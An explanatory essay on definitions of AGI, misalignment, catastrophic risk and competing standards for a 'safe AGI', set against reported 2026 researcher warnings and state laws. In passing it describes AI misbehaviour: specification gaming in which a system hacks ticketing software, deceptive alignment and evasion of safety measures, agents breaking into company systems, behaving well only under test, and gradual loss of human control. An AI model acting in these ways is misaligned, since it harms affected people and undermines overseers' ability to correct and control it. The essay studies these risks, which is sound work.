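# What "Safe AGI" Means, and What the Case for Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI Claims

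## What AGI, misalignment and catastrophe mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Several companies intend to build it. Some of their researchers believe that AGI, or more powerful systems that might follow it, could kill everyone on Earth, while other researchers consider this speculation. In September 2026, posts by two researchers on the social platform X brought the dispute to an unusually large audience.

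On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His central claim, quoted in Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, was that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that many senior staff tone this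 down for the press and express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that this figure is his personal judgement, not a company forecast. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

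Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told the news site Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to win would affect it later. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* also reports that he left before any of his shares vested, which counts somewhat, in his case, against the suspicion that such warnings are meant to make the products look all-powerful. MyJoyOnline's *Anthropic safety researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and said he worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. The posts are therefore good evidence of what some insiders believe about future systems, but neither researcher offered a new measurement or experiment to support those beliefs.

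Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering measures including a "kill switch" for rogue systems. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* quotes him as saying, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet". A law that bans superintelligence has to define it, and most of the terms in this argument have more than one definition.

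### AGI, superintelligence and agents

Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI "that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's briefing *AGI*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR is an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

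The two definitions are similar, but a system can meet one and not the other. For example, a program might answer any question in law, medicine or engineering as well as a professional would, but do nothing until somebody types a question. It could well be AGI by Google DeepMind's definition. It would not meet OpenAI's, because it is not highly autonomous and it matches people but does not outperform them. OpenAI's definition also covers economically valuable work, much of which is physical, such as nursing and building, while Google DeepMind's covers only cognitive tasks, including those that nobody pays for.

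In a 2023 paper, Google DeepMind researchers also set out a finer scheme, with levels of AGI that run from "Emerging", which matches an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms every skilled person. METR notes that ChatGPT and Gemini counted as "Emerging AGI" under this scheme. Yet in April 2025 Dragan and colleagues, writing for the same company, said that AGI "could be here within the coming years". Both statements can be true, because the scheme counts systems as AGI well below the level Dragan and colleagues meant.

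Other definitions are based on economic results rather than human ability. METR lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10%. A company might earn $100 billion from a system that is worse than people at most tasks, so a system could meet the profit definition without being AGI in either of the senses above. METR's own working definition is stricter than most. It requires the AI to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complex projects that last for months. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Most of the definitions based on ability require breadth and use humans as the standard of comparison, and Google DeepMind's wording adds the least to those two requirements.

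AGI may also be the wrong threshold for judging when AI becomes dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September 2026 passage quoted by CBS News that AI "does not need to match or exceed all human capabilities" to become very useful or very dangerous; it only has to surpass enough of them. A system that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers but has poor judgement about everything else could do serious damage without meeting most definitions of AGI.

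Superintelligence is a higher standard, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. METR describes it as more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is superhuman at only one game. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence as surpassing "human-level cognition", a lower standard that a system slightly better than an ordinary person might meet.

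Coxon's phrase "self-improving superintelligence" combines two ideas. Swoboda and colleagues trace the first, self-improvement, to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about a machine able to improve its own intelligence. Each improvement would make the machine better at making further ones, and the cycle might carry it far past human ability in a short time. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It is a prediction about how superintelligence might arrive and isn't part of the definition, so a system that reached the same ability through fifty years of human work would also qualify.

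An AI agent is a system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools and with little supervision. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* contrasts an AI that only answers questions with an agent that can browse the internet, write and run code, and use other software. The term describes how a system is used, not how intelligent it is, so the same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another. CBS News conflates agency with intelligence when it describes superintelligence as an "agent" smarter than the sharpest human minds, though a superintelligence that only answered questions is at least conceivable. The distinction matters in practice because the systems behind the computer break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 were agents, and the break-ins mattered regardless of whether those systems were superintelligent.

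### Accident, misuse and misalignment

AI can cause harm in several ways, and the differences lie in what the people involved wanted and what the system was pursuing.

In an accident, nobody wants the harm and the system is pursuing the right goal, but something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to calculate doses. The system is pursuing the goal the doctors intended, a safe dose, but it misreads a decimal point and recommends ten times the correct amount.

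Dragan and colleagues define misuse as when a person "deliberately uses an AI system for harmful purposes". A poisoner who asks a chemistry model for a lethal compound is misusing it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration of what a malicious user could do. Researchers asked a system for designing medicines to generate potential chemical warfare agents, and it did as they asked, producing thousands.

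Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues a goal that differs from what people intended. In an example from Dragan and colleagues, a person asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and the system hacks into the ticketing software to take seats that other people already hold. The person gets tickets, but also intended, without saying so, that the system would buy available seats honestly. Reaching a goal by a route that nobody intended is called specification gaming. Google DeepMind also studies a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a system becomes aware that its goals conflict with its instructions and deliberately tries to bypass safety measures.

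A system can be misaligned without being dangerous, as the stolen cinema seat shows. The damage depends on what the system can do and what people have given it access to. The definition does not settle whether misalignment could ever lead to deaths on a large scale.

Alignment is the opposite condition, a match between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Developers and users can want different things. A chatbot that refuses to help the poisoner follows its developer's intentions but not its user's. If it helps, the misuse happens because the system is doing what the user wants. Better alignment with users would therefore do nothing by itself to prevent misuse and might make it easier.

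A second ambiguity is whether alignment means matching human intentions or human values. Dragan and colleagues write that AGI "has to be aligned with human values", but in the next sentence they define misalignment by reference to human intentions. A system that carries out a cruel person's instructions exactly is aligned with that person's intentions but, on most views of human values, not with those values. The rival definitions of a "safe" AGI have the same ambiguity.

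The categories matter because their remedies differ. Google DeepMind proposes to counter misuse by restricting access to dangerous capabilities and preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Keeping criminals out would not help if the system itself were pursuing the wrong goal. For misalignment, the company relies on better training, methods that help people judge answers on subjects beyond their understanding, and a second AI system that monitors the first for actions that do not fit its instructions.

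Writers divide the field in different ways. Google DeepMind lists a fourth area, structural risks, which usually means harms for which no single person or system is at fault. Coxon's complaint about a race between companies, each afraid to stop because another will carry on, fits there better than under misuse or accident. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse and treat misaligned goals separately. METR uses the headings malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and "malfunctions" could cover both the wrong dose and the stolen seat. A total for "accidents" under one scheme may therefore include cases classified as misalignment under another.

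### Grades of harm

The outcomes that people have in mind when they speak of an AI catastrophe also differ, and by a great deal. In order, they are:

1. A mass-casualty disaster, which kills a very large number of people while governments, trade and technical knowledge survive. A man-made epidemic that health services eventually bring under control would be an example. No agreed number of deaths marks the lower limit.
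2. A collapse of civilisation, in which the institutions and supply systems that keep large populations alive fail across much of the world. The survivors might rebuild over generations, or they might never manage it.
3. Permanent disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to steer their own future and have no means of getting it back.
4. Extinction, in which no human being is left. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this to CNN as "literally everyone on the planet dying", in an article that Scripps News republished.

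The grades are ordered by how much of humanity's future each outcome takes away. The number of deaths does not rise steadily from one grade to the next. The clearest example is the third grade, which need not involve any deaths.

Suppose companies, armies and government departments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide faster and usually better. At first people can overrule them. After some decades nobody understands the decisions well enough to object, and the systems control the means by which people could overrule them. Everyone is alive, and many may be comfortable, but people could not change course if they wanted to. METR's account of loss of control includes this kind of case, since it ranges from people passively giving up oversight to AI systems actively undermining it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of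 AI development, has described a future in which governments reach a global agreement on AI and humans begin to colonise space. According to the CNN article, this is his most optimistic scenario, and it still ends with the machines taking over. Disempowerment can also lead to extinction if the systems in control have no reason to keep people alive, but that claim needs a further argument.

Showing that AI could help someone kill millions of people is not nearly enough to show that it could kill everyone. The world has about 8.3 billion people. A disaster that killed half of them would be by far the deadliest event in history, but more than 4 billion people would survive, about as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. If it killed 99%, 83 million would remain. Those survivors might face a collapsed civilisation and further deaths from hunger and disease, but extinction requires every group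 to die out, including people on remote islands and at polar stations.

"Catastrophic risk" usually covers all four grades, though each source sets the lower limit differently. "Existential risk" is narrower. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the philosopher Toby Ord's account, in which it includes extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia from which humanity cannot recover. If a disaster killed a billion people but the world recovered, it would be catastrophic but not existential. Permanent disempowerment can be existential even if nobody dies, if one considers the resulting world bad enough.

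Coxon's "kill us all" and Hubinger's "kill all humans" both refer to the fourth grade. Someone who expects AI to contribute to a terrible epidemic, but thinks people would survive it, agrees with both that the technology is dangerous but has not accepted their claim.

### How loosely people use these terms

Public debate often ignores these distinctions. Swoboda and colleagues looked at how advocates and critics describe the risks of advanced AI, and found it "often unclear" whether "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" refer to different categories or mean the same thing. Among advocates, they cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Among critics, they cite Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. Around the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Gomez moved between "existential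 threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks", and contrasted all of them with risks that are "immediate" and "tangible". Swoboda and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem and did not count how often it occurs, so the examples can't be used to compare how often each side does this.

Gomez's terms also conflate how bad an outcome is with how soon it might come. "Long-term" refers only to timing. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk covers the next ten years, so that risk is not long-term, while a gradual loss of human control might take a century. Someone who sets aside "long-term risks" to deal with immediate ones still needs a reason to set aside the risk Hubinger describes.

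The best-known public statement on the subject also mixes grades of catastrophe. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence, signed by prominent academics and company executives, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Pandemics have killed tens of millions without threatening the survival of the species. The comparison could mean that AI deserves similar attention, or that it could do similar harm.

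Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" primarily for the risk of extinction because, they argue, the current debate is mostly about extinction anyway. This would make many arguments easier to test, since "everyone dies" is a much clearer outcome than "humanity loses its potential". The drawback is that the third grade would need another name. Ord's definition could count a world as an existential catastrophe if everyone lives but nobody can ever again overrule the machines, while the narrower usage would not.

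## Attempts to define a safe AGI exactly

People use "safe" as loosely as they use "catastrophic", but engineers in other fields have defined it exactly enough to act on. Regulators certify aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices against written standards, and two inspectors using the same standard will usually agree. An exact definition of a safe AGI would likewise need to specify which harms count and how much risk of them is acceptable, so that people who disagree about almost everything else in this debate could agree on whether a system passes.

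Researchers, legislators and companies have offered at least six standards that could serve, and an imaginary system makes it easier to compare them. Suppose a company builds an AGI that would be extremely useful, and everyone accepts the same estimate of its danger: a 2% chance that deploying it will kill more than a billion people. (How anyone could arrive at such a figure is a separate problem.)

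### A probability threshold

In 2022 Nate Soares, following Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a threshold for calling an AGI safe: the probability that its deployment kills over a billion people must be 50% or lower. If D is the number of people the system kills, and the vertical bar means "given", the condition is:

P(D > 1,000,000,000 | deployment) ≤ 0.5

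On its own this is easy to meet. A pocket calculator meets it. Soares therefore adds that the system must be useful, and he means something specific by that. It must be powerful enough to end what he calls the acute risk period, the years in which one group or another might build an AGI that kills everyone. He calls an action that achieves this a pivotal act. The full definition is then:

P(D > 1,000,000,000 | deployment) ≤ 0.5, and the system can carry out a pivotal act

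A 50% risk of a billion deaths is not safe in the ordinary sense, and Soares would want the risk to be far lower in practice. He chose this threshold because he thinks the hard part is reaching it, and that reducing the risk further would be easier. He compares the problem to finding a randomised computer procedure that gives the right answer 51% of the time instead of 50%. Finding one is hard, but its accuracy is then easy to improve by running it many times and taking the majority answer. With 10,000 runs, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, and with 40,000 the chance of a wrong majority falls below one in 10,000.

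The comparison is loose, because nobody can deploy an AGI 10,000 times and take a vote. Soares thinks a team able to bring the risk from a really powerful AGI below 50% must already have solved most of the alignment problem, and could then reduce the risk much further with little extra effort. Nobody has yet been able to test this prediction about how research would go.

The definition is precise about deaths and probability, but it excludes every toll below a billion. An AGI that was certain to kill 900 million people would pass, as would one that took permanent control of the world without killing anybody. Yudkowsky's test, in the passage that Soares builds on, is looser still and counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors. An AGI that left only a million people alive would meet Yudkowsky's test but not Soares's. Neither test sets a time limit for the deaths, and "useful" has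 no numerical threshold.

### A standard of conduct

Shane Legg (2023), a co-founder of what is now Google DeepMind, proposed a standard without probabilities in *System Two Safety*, a short talk to other researchers. He said a safe AGI would be at least as ethical as "a competent, highly ethical person", and its values would fit human values at least as well as that person's do. He added that researchers should aim higher, but that meeting this standard would already be progress, because such a person would not try to do anything as crazy as turning the world into paperclips.

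Legg then asked what any such system must have, and named three properties:

- a model of the world at least as good as a person's, which covers the likely consequences of actions and an understanding of people and their ethics
- reasoning that is at least as reliable as a person's
- a clear specification of the values and ethics that the system is to follow.

The first two are capabilities. Legg concluded that safety and capability are inseparable, because a powerful agent with a poor grasp of the world would make mistakes no competent person would. The hospital system that misread a decimal point had the right goal but would still fail his standard. Legg's definition covers usefulness with the word "competent", while Soares has to add it as a separate condition.

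His title refers to the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. An AGI built on his plan would predict the consequences of each option, compare them with the specified values and choose the most ethical action. He thought that specifying the values "isn't too hard" if people want fairly normal ones. He reasoned that a model trained on human writing has already learned what most people consider decent, so its designers only need to refer to that.

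However, knowing what decent people do is different from doing it. A successful fraudster, for example, understands honesty very well. Legg himself said that his plan works only if all three properties are "fully satisfied", but the standard includes no test for whether they are.

Competent and highly ethical people also disagree, for example about whether to eat meat or whether to break a promise in order to help a stranger. No such person has been able to run a million copies of themselves or read every email in a country, so there is no record of how a good person behaves with that much power. Legg's definition is clearest in ordinary situations, where most decent people would do the same thing.

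### Formal guarantees

Soares does not ask for proof, because he doubts that anyone will be able to prove much about systems of this kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous systems to provide something close to it. By their definition an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three components:

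- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, including the uncertainties for which nobody can give odds.
- The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability that the system violates it.

One of their simpler examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model a description of how the machine assembles DNA. The verifier would then have to show that no order from a customer can produce a sequence on the list. In symbols, the guarantee has the form:

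P(violation of the specification | world model) ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the highest acceptable probability. A complete proof brings the probability to zero, but only if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This overstates what the test shows, since a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing. Conditions may also change after the test, and an AI system that could tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test.

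A mathematical guarantee of safety depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a system will obey its specification in its world model, and the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step the system takes. After n steps, the probability that the system has obeyed the specification in the real world is at least 0.999999 to the power n. This lower bound falls to 98% after 20,000 steps, which an agent taking one step a second would reach in under six hours, and to 37% after a million steps. The true probability could be much higher.

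Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The first is that the most worrying scenarios assume an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and a world in which such plans succeed must be predictable enough to model. The second is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second reply is convincing, but the first shows only that a sufficiently accurate model could exist. That model might exist inside the AI system, in a form that people cannot check, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to model human behaviour both clearly and accurately.

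The specification may be harder still. Engineers already write exact specifications for collision avoidance in robots, where "too close" is a distance, but "harm" is harder to define. A designer could replace it with something measurable, such as the number of user complaints, but a capable system might then reduce complaints by making it difficult to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people or machines aim at it. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context. A panel of human judges relying on their intuitions is at level 1, and Legg's standard would fall roughly there. Some of the paper's own sketches of specifications are in ordinary language. The one for household robots includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans",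 which still has to be translated into mathematics.

The definition states exactly what a guarantee is, but it also gives no value for ε. Dalrymple and colleagues leave that choice to society, and want the specification to include society's own criteria for risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

### Tolerable risk and safety cases

Safety engineers have long chosen such numbers. They call a bridge or a power station safe when its remaining risk is low enough to tolerate given its benefits, and they do not usually expect that risk to be zero.

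One way to write this down is a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. A regulator might tolerate an accident that kills one worker at a chemical plant once in 1,000 years, but an explosion that kills 1,000 people only once in ten million years. The curve is exact about both harm and probability, and unlike Soares's threshold, it covers small disasters too. Developers then have to show that their system stays below the curve. Better theory can make this possible where experience alone could not. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and a deeper understanding of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

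A safety case is the document that makes the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. A safety case divides one main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For an AI agent that manages a hospital's records, the main claim might be that the agent will not endanger patients. One smaller claim would be that the agent cannot reach the drug pumps, and the evidence might be that specialists tried for a month to make it do so and failed. Another would be that a separate monitor will stop the agent if it does reach them.

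The structure shows where the argument could fail. Suppose the barrier and the monitor each fail 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. If whatever defeats the barrier also defeats the monitor, both fail 2% of the time, and the second safeguard adds nothing. Bridge engineers can often show that two parts fail for unrelated reasons, but an AI system trying to get past its safeguards might look for a method that defeats both.

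AI companies have begun to use the term. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model was misaligned.

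Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case for deployment, whereas OpenAI wants one during training. This makes sense if a system can do damage during development, and OpenAI already had an example, because its own agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each new level of capability.

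By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of their closed environments to test the barriers. It says its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review and oversee these decisions, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an outside regulator.

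A safety case is an argument that a system meets a limit, which has to come from somewhere else. The word "acceptably" refers to this limit without specifying it. The phrase "in a given context" is also particularly hard to apply to AGI. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, lists separate standards for self-driving cars, medical products and aircraft. An AGI could do most of the cognitive work in all of these fields, so its developers would have to either make a safety case for every use or restrict what the system may do.

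### Casualty thresholds in law

Legislators have chosen limits, though for a different purpose. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Both laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost identical words, but neither defines a safe model. The definitions appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law.

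A catastrophic risk under these laws is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
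- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They exclude harm from information already publicly available in a similar form and the lawful activity of the federal government. New York also excludes falls in share prices, so a model that caused a billion-dollar stock market loss and no other damage would not meet the property threshold.

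Soares's threshold is 20 million times higher than fifty people. The choice of fifty is also political. An earlier version of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. A fixed number is still useful because developers and regulators can both check a count of people against it.

They may find it harder to agree on the other half of the definition. The laws give no probability at which a risk becomes "foreseeable and material", so one developer could treat a one-in-1,000 chance as material while another ignored it. The threshold also applies only to "a single incident", so if a model helped ten unconnected poisoners kill 40 people each, 400 people would die without any one incident reaching it.

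The two laws mainly require disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that sets out its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it will respond when a model reaches them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law sets a level of catastrophic risk above which a developer may not release a model. But New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment published by the New York State Senate counts a failure to follow the company's own framework as a violation, so the company writes much of the safety standard that the state will hold it to.

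### Continued human control

All the numerical standards so far count deaths, injuries or property damage. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published a statement about a different danger, that people might lose control of their future to AI systems much more intelligent than they are. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote the statement, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

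The statement proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

The first principle is included because alignment might not be enough. According to the statement, even a perfectly aligned AI may be "beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. An AGI might fully meet Legg's standard of ethics and kill nobody, yet still make decisions that people could not understand or reverse. Soares's threshold and the two state laws do not cover this case of permanent disempowerment without deaths.

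To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are those probabilities for a passage of N words, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. At one in four, its perplexity would be 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

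The formula is exact, but it does not measure control. A company could run one copy of a model or a million, and give it a calculator or access to a bank's computers, without changing the model's perplexity. The figure also depends on which text the testers choose and how they divide it into words, so companies would need a common test before they could compare results. The limit concerns how far a model exceeds people, and a perplexity of 4 does not by itself show that.

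For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes to focus on monitorability, which *Managing frontier AI risk* describes as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down. Monitorability is closer than perplexity to what most people mean by control, although someone can monitor a system well and still be unable to stop it. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

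The statement gives no figure for any of its limits and doesn't define control, and the two principles don't settle which people should have it. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would be a human in control of AI. OpenAI also defends individual freedom and warns against concentrated power in the statement, so it clearly does not want that outcome, but an exact definition would need to exclude it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI competes with the companies that the shared standards would restrict. But it has also published its own perplexity results over time, which it considers commercially sensitive, and says it paused work on its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost".

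### The 2% system under each definition

The six definitions give very different results for the imaginary AGI with a 2% chance of killing more than a billion people.

| Definition | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares's threshold | Safe | A risk above 50%, or too little power for a pivotal act |
| Legg's ethical person | No verdict | Knowing where the 2% comes from |
| Guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues) | Not safe without a verified guarantee | A verified limit of 2%, if society accepts that level |
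| Tolerable risk | Not safe on any plausible curve | A decision to tolerate far more risk from AI than from bridges |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably a catastrophic risk, but no ban on release | The company's own framework |
| OpenAI's human control | No verdict | Figures for the limits, and a definition of control |

Only Soares's definition clearly counts the system as safe, assuming the system can carry out a pivotal act. Yet the system's expected death toll is at least 2% of a billion, or 20 million people. If the disaster killed all 8.3 billion people, the expected toll would be 166 million.

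The strongest defence of this result is that refusing to deploy the system might be worse. Suppose that, without it, there is a 10% chance that somebody else's AGI kills everyone. The expected number of deaths from waiting is 830 million. If deploying the system removes that danger but introduces a 2% chance of extinction, it saves 664 million lives on average. This can justify deployment, but only if the 10% estimate is right and the system does remove the other danger. Even then, the argument shows that deploying is less dangerous than waiting, which is not what most people mean by "safe".

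If 35 companies each deployed such a system, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one system killed more than a billion people would be slightly over 50%. The group would then fail Soares's definition of safety even though each system met it. His condition about usefulness partly answers this, because a system that ended the acute risk period should make the other 34 unnecessary.

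Ordinary engineering practice gives strong reason to reject this AGI. Its 2% chance of failure is five times the 0.4% chance that a modern bridge collapses in a decade, and its failure would kill more than a billion people, whereas a bridge collapse might kill dozens. The bridge figure is an actual record rather than an official limit, but societal risk curves become stricter as the death toll rises. A curve that allowed this AGI would therefore have to tolerate a higher probability of a billion deaths than bridges actually have of killing a few dozen people. No regulator has drawn a societal risk curve for AGI, and without one a safety case would have no limit to compare the 2% against.

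Under Legg's definition, whether the system counts as safe depends on how the deaths would happen. If it would knowingly take a 2% risk of killing a billion people, it is not safe, because most highly ethical people would refuse to take that risk. If the 2% is the chance that training has given it bad values, it has a 98% chance of meeting the definition, and Legg does not say how sure its developers must be. If the danger is that criminals will steal and alter the system, it may still meet the definition, since its own conduct may be faultless.

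Whether the laws apply also depends on how the deaths would happen. Deaths from a biological weapon that the system helped to design would count, as would deaths after the system escaped its developer's control. A 2% chance of either would almost certainly be material if everyone accepted the estimate. The company would then have to assess the risk and publish a summary, and releasing the system would break the law if the company's own framework ruled out a risk that large. New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is five cents per expected death, but it leaves any liability under other laws in place.

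OpenAI's standard is the hardest to apply. The company has pledged never to build superintelligence in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future." If the 2% is the chance that people lose control, the pledge might rule the system out, but its wording leaves unclear whether a small chance of losing control counts as surrendering it.

A system that kills nobody can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose an AGI cures most diseases and makes everyone richer, but after 20 years no government can overrule it. It is safe by Soares's definition. It poses no catastrophic risk under either state law, because evading control counts only if it leads to deaths, serious injuries or major property damage. Of the six standards, OpenAI's is the only one written mainly to prevent that outcome.

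## The view that "safe AGI" has no single meaning

People often mean different things by "safe AGI", which is partly why six standards can give such different results for one system. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes several factions with different fears. Members of the "tech right" worry that regulation would let China overtake the United States in AI. Some of President Trump's populist supporters worry that powerful AI companies could undermine the American economy. Either group could ask for "safe" AI without having extinction in mind.

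Critics argue that researchers disagree about which harms count, that "alignment" means little until someone says whose wishes the system should match, and that the field's founders used "safety" to mean an aim most people don't share.

### Which harms count

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe three ideas of what the field covers:

- On the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI. A study of why a recruitment program rejects women counts, and so does a study of bioweapons.
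- On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems.
- On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies how a system could cause harm, estimates how likely each harm is, and recommends ways to reduce the total risk. Research belongs if it uses those methods.

An engineer's work testing hospital software for wrong doses counts as safety research under the Safety and Engineering Conceptions, but not under the Catastrophic Conception. The Engineering Conception excludes a philosopher's work on whether almost any intelligent agent would seek power, while the Safety and Catastrophic Conceptions include it.

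Harding and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish the concept people think they are applying (the manifest concept) from the one that guides their decisions (the operative concept). A restaurant critic might sincerely claim to judge only the food, yet never give a good review to a place without tablecloths. Similarly, many AI safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but they treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defined the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harms, then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risk. Most of the evidence is quotations like this one, which show that the narrower usage is common, but not how much it affects which research gets funded.

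Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception for two reasons. First, it explains what the field's accepted projects have in common. Much of the field's central work, such as research into how a model arrives at its answers, concerns existing systems as much as future ones, and the Catastrophic Conception would exclude a lot of it. Second, small and large harms can have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

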